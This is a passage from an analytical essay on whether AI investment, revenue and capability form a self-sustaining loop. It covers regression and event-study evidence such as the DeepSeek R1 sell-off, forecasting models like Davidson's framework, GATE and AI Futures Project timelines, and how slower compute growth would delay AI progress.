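With the highest estimate, even 9 percent would be enough. But a tenfold yearly gain and a slope of 6.5 together imply much faster progress than the index has recorded. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the slope would have to be about 3.7 to match the measured pace, which would raise the threshold to 13 percent. So the loop still falls short, though by a smaller margin than the headline figures imply.

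### An illustrative estimate for the revenue loop

This calculation is original and meant only as an illustration. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, the gain of the customers' loop would be about 1.0, which is the elasticity of revenue to capability (0.154) times the slope of 6.5.

Suppose half of the revenue growth, measured in logarithms, had other causes, such as more sales staff or distribution through cloud platforms. Fifteen points would then account for a 3.2-fold rise in revenue instead of a tenfold one, and the gain would be 0.5. The gain would fall further if extra spending raised chip prices. If spending 50 percent more buys only 25 percent more chips, each 1 percent of extra spending buys about 0.55 percent more chips, and the gain drops to about 0.28.

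Revenue also pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve algorithms. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the gain through this channel is about two-thirds as large as the gain through training compute. The table combines both channels with the core research loop, using the three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Assumptions, each row adding one | Training compute | Experiments and AI researchers | Core research loop | Total |
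|---|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue growth comes from capability | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| Half of it has other causes | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Extra money raises chip prices | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| AI speeds up only the labour part of research | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The totals fall on both sides of one, so the data don't settle whether the combined loops are strong enough. The top row's total of 2.2 is hard to believe, because it should make progress speed up noticeably, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. That straight line can't rule out a total slightly above one, since money takes a year or two to produce a better model. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues also includes an economic loop, but it calculates the consequences of assumed levels of automation, so it can't replace the missing measurements.

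### Why a simple regression misleads

A regression of revenue on capability mixes the effect of better models on revenue with the effect of revenue on models. Suppose one ECI point raises revenue by 5 percent, and laboratories spend the extra revenue on compute, which raises capability at the slope of 6.5. Suppose also that chance events unrelated to either effect move revenue by around 30 percent and capability by around two points. The regression estimate would then be about 10 percent per point, twice the true effect, and more data would not correct it.

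Shared expectations bias the result in the same direction, because optimistic investors pay for sales staff and compute at the same time. Budgets also depend on investors directly. OpenAI's revenue covered only 38 percent of its costs in 2025, so even an accurate estimate of how capability affects revenue would miss most of the money that paid for its next models.

There is also little data. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The frontier score on the capability index rises by about 3.5 points in a typical quarter, which at an elasticity of 0.154 should have raised revenue by about 70 percent. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply later in the year, while the index kept rising at the same pace. Over a few months, prices, products and available compute can affect revenue more than the capability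 score does.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for OpenAI's o1-mini is about five points wide, equal to more than four months of progress. Such random errors make a regression understate the effect of capability, which partly offsets the biases that exaggerate it, though no one knows by how much.

The choice of scale can change the result too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under a standard scaling law. Going from 90 to 95 percent correct therefore takes the same multiple of compute as going from 95 to 97.5 percent. The benefit of compute appears to vanish on a percentage scale but stays constant on a scale that counts halvings of the error rate. The ECI behaves more like the second scale, so an estimate of how revenue responds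 to a benchmark percentage can't be multiplied by an estimate of how compute affects ECI points.

### How share prices respond to new models

An event study avoids some of these problems by looking at a few days around a piece of news. Researchers compare how a company's shares moved with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. A company's hiring, prices and data centres hardly change within a week, so they can't explain the difference.

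*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) applies the method to releases by frontier laboratories. It measures AI use from 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models, and ranks listed companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in that use. Over the five days around a frontier release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 percent, or by 0.9 percent after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant.

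The result suggests that new models change what investors expect companies to earn, but it measures only the surprise. If investors already expected an excellent model, its release may not move prices, even though its capability justified an earlier rise. When Borri and colleagues left out the weeks of frontier releases, more than half of the return advantage of exposed companies remained. This remaining advantage could reflect gradual changes in expectations or a reward for risk.

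The study also does not measure how much money companies later raise or spend. The investors' route requires capability to affect share prices and share prices to affect investment, and an event study of releases estimates only the first effect.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

The fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released R1 shows that a large price movement can be poor evidence of a loop. R1 stood out mainly for its low cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the reported training cost of its base model as $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

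The sell-off came a week after R1's release. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store by 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the loss at about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value in stock market history.

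A basic event study subtracts the price movement that investors would have expected from the market alone. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 percent. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, the market accounted for 3 percentage points of its 17 percent fall, and news about Nvidia accounted for the other 14, or about $485 billion of its market value. But Nvidia was a large part of the index, so its own fall caused some of the market's, and subtracting the market's movement removes part of the effect. Taboga makes no such adjustment and warns that his figures are not estimates of causal effects, partly because companies were also reporting their earnings.

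Nvidia's largest customers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, increased their combined capex from roughly $250 billion in 2024 to $410 billion in 2025. On 24 January 2025 Meta had announced capex of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, and it spent about $72 billion. On 4 February Alphabet announced plans for about $75 billion, and two days later Amazon indicated that it would spend about $100 billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

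Dividing the rise in capex by the fall in Nvidia's shares misleadingly implies that each 1 percent fall raised capex by almost 4 percent. Much of the year's construction was already under way, so spending would probably have risen without R1, and it might have risen more. No one can observe what Alphabet would have planned if DeepSeek had released nothing.

R1's release also brought several kinds of news with opposite effects. Cheaper training means a laboratory needs fewer chips for a given model, but cheaper models attract more use, which requires more chips. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga regards this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption. The growth fits this explanation, but better models and AI agents would have increased use anyway.

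Nvidia is also the wrong company for testing whether share prices control AI spending, because it had plenty of cash and did not need to sell shares. Shares in two of its customers rose, Meta's by 1.9 percent and Amazon's by 0.2 percent, so raising money became no harder for them. A better test would involve laboratories that depend on selling shares.

The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 came closer to such a test. K3 was near the frontier, but Moonshot charged prices similar to those of its American competitors and did not claim that its training was unusually cheap. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5 percent, but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. Shares in two smaller Chinese laboratories fell much more, with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) down 35 percent and MiniMax down 17 percent, while the conglomerates Alibaba and Tencent lost about 1 percent each.

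After a 35 percent fall, Z.ai has to issue 54 percent more shares to raise the same money. If Z.ai and MiniMax later cut research spending more than Alibaba and Tencent do, that would be some evidence for the investors' route. But they might also cut it because K3 took customers they had hoped to win, which would make research less worthwhile at any share price. A wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected markets over the same days.

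### Shocks from outside the industry

A change that laboratories neither chose nor caused can separate the effect of compute from the effect of expected success. The US rule of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could be such a change. Researchers could compare laboratories that rented heavily before the rule with those that mostly used chips in China. Suppose the heavy renters end up with half the compute they would otherwise have had, and over the next year their models gain 8 ECI points while the others gain 11. The 3-point difference would imply a slope of about 4.3 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, compared with 6.5 in the regression.

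This comparison assumes that both groups would have progressed equally without the rule, which might be false because ambitious laboratories may rent more chips. Stockpiling, smuggling and copying from American models would reduce the measured effect of losing compute. A study of this kind estimates how compute affects capability, so estimating how capability affects money would require a separate shock.

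Tax changes could show how much investment rises when capital gets cheaper. Eric Zwick and James Mahon, in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), compared American industries that benefited to different degrees from earlier rules on deducting equipment costs. They found that the rules raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10 percent in 2001–2004 and 17 percent in 2008–2010, relative to other equipment. Small firms responded much more than large ones. The full deduction available since January 2025 lowers the effective price of chips by about 3 percent, and all the large hyperscalers could use it at once. Its effect would be hard to detect in a year when their capex rose by more than 60 percent.

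Researchers who can't find an outside shock often use lead-lag regressions, which test whether changes in capability predict later revenue, or changes in revenue predict later compute. These regressions can measure delays, but they can't show what causes what when executives buy compute in advance for revenue they expect. They also need more data than exists. Anthropic's accounts from the start of 2025 to September 2026 cover seven quarters. A regression with two earlier quarters of both revenue and capability has five coefficients and only five usable quarters, so it would fit perfectly even if the numbers were random. Monthly run rates would add points, but mostly along the same upward trend.

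### Measurements inside a laboratory

An easier way to estimate how much each input contributes to research is to use a laboratory's budget. If the laboratory spends efficiently, its last dollar on compute produces as much progress as its last dollar on staff. Under that assumption, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. For example, a laboratory that spends 60 percent of its research budget on compute for experiments would get about 0.6 percent more research effort from 1 percent more of that compute.

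Cunningham and colleagues extend this method to AI researchers. Older data from Epoch AI imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the previous quality. Multiplying that percentage by AI researchers' share of research spending gives the gain in research effort per point. For that gain to reach 15 percent at the higher value, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending. At the lower value, the gain would fall just short of 15 percent even if they accounted for all of it. However, the 15 to 30 percent range combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and no laboratory has published the spending share.

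The method is less reliable when chips are scarce. A laboratory that can't buy all the chips it wants may spend a small share of its budget on compute even though more compute would greatly speed up its research. Budgets also reflect managers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

Laboratories could also ask their managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Suppose managers answer that doubling either one alone would speed up research by 10 percent, but doubling both would speed it up by 100 percent. Two gains of 10 percent compound to only 21 percent, so these answers would mean that having too little of either one limits the gain from adding more of the other. An AI system that replaced only the researchers would then speed up research very little.

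People can misjudge such effects badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A laboratory would learn more by assigning extra compute or staff to research teams at random and comparing their progress. The teams that got more would then be similar, on average, to the others in talent and prospects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by giving teams extra AI labour rather than extra staff.

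A laboratory could test the 15 percent threshold by randomly assigning different models to its research teams. The effect of one ECI point is too small to detect, so it might compare models eight points apart. If each point raises research output by 15 percent, teams with the better model should do about 3.1 times as much research. At 9 percent a point, they should do about twice as much. Research progress is hard to score, though, and teams share ideas, which would narrow the measured gap between groups. An experiment inside one laboratory also can't measure how customers or investors respond.

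### Available data and the missing figure

Public data have improved a great deal since Anthropic's listing, but they cover some links much better than others.

| Link | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money to compute | Hyperscalers' capex, Anthropic's compute costs and commitments, Epoch AI's estimates of chip supply | Contract prices, and how laboratories divide their compute |
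| Compute to capability | ECI scores with margins of error, training compute for older models | Training compute since 2024, algorithmic efficiency at several scales, spending on data |
| Capability to research | Staff surveys and benchmarks of AI research | Spending on AI researchers, and the share of technical advances they produce |
| Capability to revenue | Anthropic's quarterly accounts, run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue by model, and by whether customers depend on investors' money |
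| Capability to funding | Valuations at each share sale, Anthropic's daily share price | How financing costs respond to capability |

Laboratories have most of the missing numbers and could publish growth rates and shares without revealing their methods. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures of how laboratories allocate their compute, as a step towards pacing AI development. These disclosures would also help to estimate the research loop.

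The effect of capability on financing costs is harder to estimate, because no laboratory knows it. Cunningham and colleagues ask for credible estimates of how the cost of raising money through shares or debt changes with capability. A crude estimate can be made from Anthropic's valuation, which rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while the frontier rose by perhaps 23 points. That gives an elasticity of about 0.14. Multiplying it by 6.5 would put the gain of the investors' loop at 0.9, assuming that Anthropic sells the same stake each time and chip prices stay constant. But this attributes the whole rise in valuation to capability, including the part that came from Anthropic's sales growth or investors' enthusiasm for AI in general.

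Anthropic's daily share price makes a better estimate possible. If forecasters publish their expected ECI score before each release, researchers can compare the difference between the actual and expected scores with the change in the share price. Suppose forecasters expect the score to rise three points, it rises five, and Anthropic's shares rise 6 percent more than similar companies'. Each unexpected point would then be worth about 3 percent, and the gain of the investors' loop would be about 0.2 instead of 0.9. Researchers would need many releases to get a reliable average, and would have to make the same comparison for the interest rates on Anthropic's new debt.

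## Forecasts that model investment explicitly

The simplest forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend without modeling investment. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) does this with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 218 days. After eight doublings, or 4.8 years, the horizon would reach about 166 hours, a month of work, so AI would manage month-long tasks in autumn 2029.

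The trend forecast's only changing input is the date, so it gives the same answer whether investors double their funding in 2027 or withdraw it. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every seven months because laboratories' compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth drops to twofold a year and the horizon's growth slows in proportion, each doubling takes 14 months. After two years, the trend forecast predicts that AI can complete tasks 10.8 times as long as at the start, while the investment forecast predicts 3.3 times.

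The two forecasts agree as long as funding grows at its old pace, so a trend's good record during a boom is no evidence that it will hold when the boom ends. METR's researchers didn't expect a perfectly steady trend either. They thought limits on compute would slow it somewhat, more work on algorithms would partly offset this, and AI systems would speed up research once their time horizons reached tens of hours.

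### Davidson's framework, where spending jumps

Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote the model of explosive growth with Halperin, built a forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023 that was an early one to include investment. Its main inputs are estimates of effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value.

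Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, has more economic impact and attracts more investment. He assumes that spending starts to grow faster once AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, because enough companies and governments then notice its potential.

The model's central estimate was that AI would go from handling 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent in about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. To cover a 10,000-fold gap in three years, effective compute has to grow about 21-fold each year. The next table shows how long it would take to cover the gap at slower growth rates, if algorithms improve threefold a year.

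| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Time to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year (flat budgets, cheaper chips) | 4.5 times | 6.1 years |
| 2.5 times a year (recent growth in chip supply) | 7.5 times | 4.6 years |
| 5 times a year (the trend since 2020) | 15 times | 3.4 years |

The switch is the framework's most important economic assumption, and it is crude. Investors in the model don't compare costs with profits, so poor returns can't make them stop investing. Davidson considered this a significant weakness.

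Something like the jump in spending in Davidson's model has since happened. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about three times as much on capex in 2026 as they did in 2024. But nobody measured whether AI could do 6 percent of cognitive tasks when the surge began, and investors may have been paying for what they expected it to do later. An early boom also doesn't necessarily mean that full automation will come early. If the hardest tasks need far more compute than Davidson thought, and the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks stays the same, spending jumps earlier in the model and full automation comes later.

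### GATE, where a planner chooses the budget

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the switch with a calculation of returns. Users set the cost of compute, the returns to hardware and software research, the compute needed to automate every task, and how easily one kind of work can replace another. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, AI hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner chooses the split that gives people the most total benefit from consumption over time, counting future benefits for less.

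Spending in GATE therefore comes before revenue. The planner builds data centres that produce little at first if they will bring full automation forward. Adjustment costs, which make faster investment more expensive, limit how quickly the planner builds. They apply to both compute and ordinary capital. For ordinary capital, the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), uses the formula **cost = I + aI²/(2K)**, where K is the existing stock, I is the amount added in a year and a sets how steeply costs rise with the pace of investment. With a equal to one year, adding a tenth to the stock in a year costs 5 percent more than the capital's base price, and doubling the stock costs 50 percent more.

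Tasks that people still have to do also limit growth. In GATE's default settings, even an unlimited supply of AI workers for 30 percent of tasks would raise the economy's effective labour only about 2.5-fold if the displaced people move to the other tasks, and about 1.7-fold if they can't. Gains of this size are still large over a few years, so growth in the model accelerates sharply well before AI can do every task.

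Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In the default simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output, and the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho say that growth figure is extremely unlikely to be correct. Epoch recommends using the results to understand how the loops work, without trusting the quantities.

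The $25 trillion is about 60 times what the four largest hyperscalers spent on capex that year. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be missing something investors can see. That second explanation seems stronger to me than they allow, because of who chooses how much to invest.

 The planner collects every benefit of automation, and no investor can.

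Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Bringing full automation forward by a year could be worth a large part of that to the planner. A laboratory that expected to keep 2 percent of that value would pay at most $1 trillion, and half as much if it thought full automation had a 50 percent chance of happening. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, also noted that the model solves only for what a planner would choose and doesn't work out what a market would do.

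Epoch's GATE model has an optional setting for benefits that investors can't capture, but it barely changes the initial investment, probably because it lowers the returns to research but not the returns to buying chips. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks has a larger effect, cutting the initial investment to around 15 percent of world output. GATE helps show why people who expect full automation would spend far ahead of revenue, but it is a poor guide to how much they will spend.

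### The AI Futures Project, where revenue is a gauge

The AI Futures Project uses the relationship between revenue and the capability index to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading laboratory would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast is based on the laboratory's current revenue, the growth rate of that revenue, and a guess at how much the laboratory will be earning when it reaches that milestone.

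In this method, revenue does not fund compute. The compute path is a separate input, which the forecasters had last updated in December 2025. A slowdown in data-centre construction would delay the forecast, because the index would rise more slowly and revenue with it. But a collapse in sales would not affect the compute available for the next model, whereas at a real laboratory it would reduce it.

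The growth rate and the guess about revenue at the milestone matter most. The table starts from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and uses two invented milestones.

| Revenue growth | Leader reaches $1 trillion | Leader reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 6 times a year | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3.1 times a year | January 2029 | January 2031 |

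If growth is 5 to 7 times a year, as the forecasters assumed, even a tenfold error in the milestone moves the date by only a year or so. Anthropic's run rate grew more slowly than that, at an annual pace of 3.1 times between May and September and 4.8 times in October.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the revenue method gave nearly the same date as two others, one based on time horizons and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. This made Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because all three methods use the same model of growth in effective compute and the same people chose the parameters. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

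### The limit set by the size of the economy

In all of these forecasts, spending can't grow much faster than the economy for long. The four largest hyperscalers plan up to $740 billion of capex for 2026, 1.8 times what they spent in 2025. The table continues that growth and compares the spending with American output of about $32 trillion a year. In the second-to-last column, output grows at 5 percent a year including inflation, and in the last column it grows at the 23 percent that GATE predicted for the world in 2027.

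| Year | Capex | Share of today's US output | Share if output grows 5% a year | Share if output grows 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.33 trillion | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 2028 | $2.40 trillion | 7.5% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| 2029 | $4.32 trillion | 13.5% | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| 2030 | $7.77 trillion | 24.3% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

The projected increase to 2027 is plausible, given that Kress of Nvidia forecast spending of about $1.3 trillion by the five largest hyperscalers. By 2030, however, four companies would be spending more than all American businesses and households now invest in buildings, equipment, software and homes. That investment is a little under a fifth of US output.

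The comparison with the United States alone is somewhat unfair, because these companies build in many countries and raise money worldwide. The 2030 figure is about 6.5 percent of world output, which is around $120 trillion. There is also no fixed limit on the share of output that can go to a single purpose. The United States spent more than a third of its output on the Second World War, but its government could tax, ration and borrow to do it, while companies have to persuade investors.

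Once capex stops rising as a share of output, it can grow only as fast as output. If output grew 5 percent a year and chips gave 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, the amount of compute bought would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. If training compute slowed in the same way, the slope of 6.5 from Cunningham and colleagues implies that its contribution to the capability index would fall from 6.4 points a year to 2.9.

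AI can postpone this by raising output, but even output growth of 23 percent a year would delay capex reaching the 24 percent share by only about two years. Output would have to grow by 80 percent a year to hold the share constant while capex grew 1.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and wider economic growth as possible limits on future compute. Capex growth has to slow unless the feedback from AI to output to compute becomes much stronger than national accounts have shown so far.

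### How slower compute growth delays longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what such a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas become harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. This gives:

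**growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute**

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues put e at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With these values, increasing training compute alone tenfold would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Increasing experimental compute tenfold as well would eventually make it about 7.7 times as long, because algorithms would improve too.

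To check whether e stays constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

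Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, reported in September 2025, and held growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that. In their projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI can complete month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies.

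Harder milestones have longer delays because AI is further from reaching them when the slowdown starts. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late, and one six doublings away comes three and a half years late. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the slope would keep flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

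Adding human researchers changes little: halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The forecast depends most on the assumption that AI researchers can't make up for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no research loop that runs on software alone, and say their forecast holds only until one begins.

The spending forecast is out of date too. Anthropic's more recent compute contracts also imply slower growth in spending to 2030, but signed contracts nearly always do, because the company hasn't yet signed those for later years.

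### Slowing from 2027 or speeding up

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One of his arguments, from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), is that reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to scale as its share of training compute grows. When it used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a laboratory could increase it tenfold and raise the total training bill by only 9 percent. Once the two use equal compute, the same increase makes the bill 5.5 times as large. Some recent progress may therefore have come from cheap increases in reinforcement learning that are no longer available to laboratories.

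The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has shortened its timelines. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. All the project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

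In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. In OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, the tasks are much shorter, and their length at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

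These findings can all be true. AI may speed up the checkable parts of Anthropic's research while managing only short stretches of messy work at OpenAI. METR's estimate is the best evidence for acceleration because it draws on a laboratory's internal data, but it covers one company and its range is wide. Epoch's index of released models had shown no similar acceleration. On the evidence so far, forecasts should treat a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 as a serious possibility, but not as the default. The case for a funding-driven slowdown is stronger for 2029 and 2030 than for 2027, since the compute for next year's models is largely paid for or under contract.

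### Results that would favour each forecast

The cut-offs in this table are rough judgements, based on the growth rates above.

| Result | Favours slowing | Favours continued or faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest hyperscalers' capex in 2027 | Under $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion or more |
| Their plans for 2028 | Flat or lower | Above $2 trillion |
| Leading laboratory's run rate, October 2027 | Under $250 billion | $400 billion or more |
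| Rise in the capability index in 2027 | Under 10 points | About 15 points for the trend, 25 for acceleration |
| The same in 2028 | Under 10 points | 15 points or more |
| Length of real research tasks AI completes | Grows more slowly than benchmark time horizons | Catches up with them |

Capability in 2027 will mainly test the forecasts of AI-driven acceleration, because that year's models will use compute that companies ordered in 2025 and 2026. If investors cut funding in 2027, the effect should appear in the index in 2028 or later. Strong capability growth in 2027 would therefore be little evidence about whether the boom can continue after a funding cut.

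The most informative case would be a laboratory whose compute growth slows while its access to AI researchers keeps improving. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that the laboratory's progress would slow roughly in proportion to its compute growth. If progress held steady or sped up instead, the research loop would be producing gains that had previously come from investment.

Lifland and colleagues count an AI researcher as superhuman if a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. A company that can have both may keep both, so continued hiring would not settle whether a superhuman AI researcher had arrived. Percentage scores are also a poor test. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing, as long as both benefit from better chips and algorithms.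 Benchmark scores near 100 percent would level off regardless of investment, so forecasters need measures without a ceiling, such as the length of tasks an AI can complete.

Deliberate pauses could also be mistaken for a funding slowdown. The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that laboratories go as fast as they technically can, but Anthropic has already postponed a large training run. If laboratories published when they delayed a run and for how long, forecasters could subtract the delay before comparing the results with their predictions.
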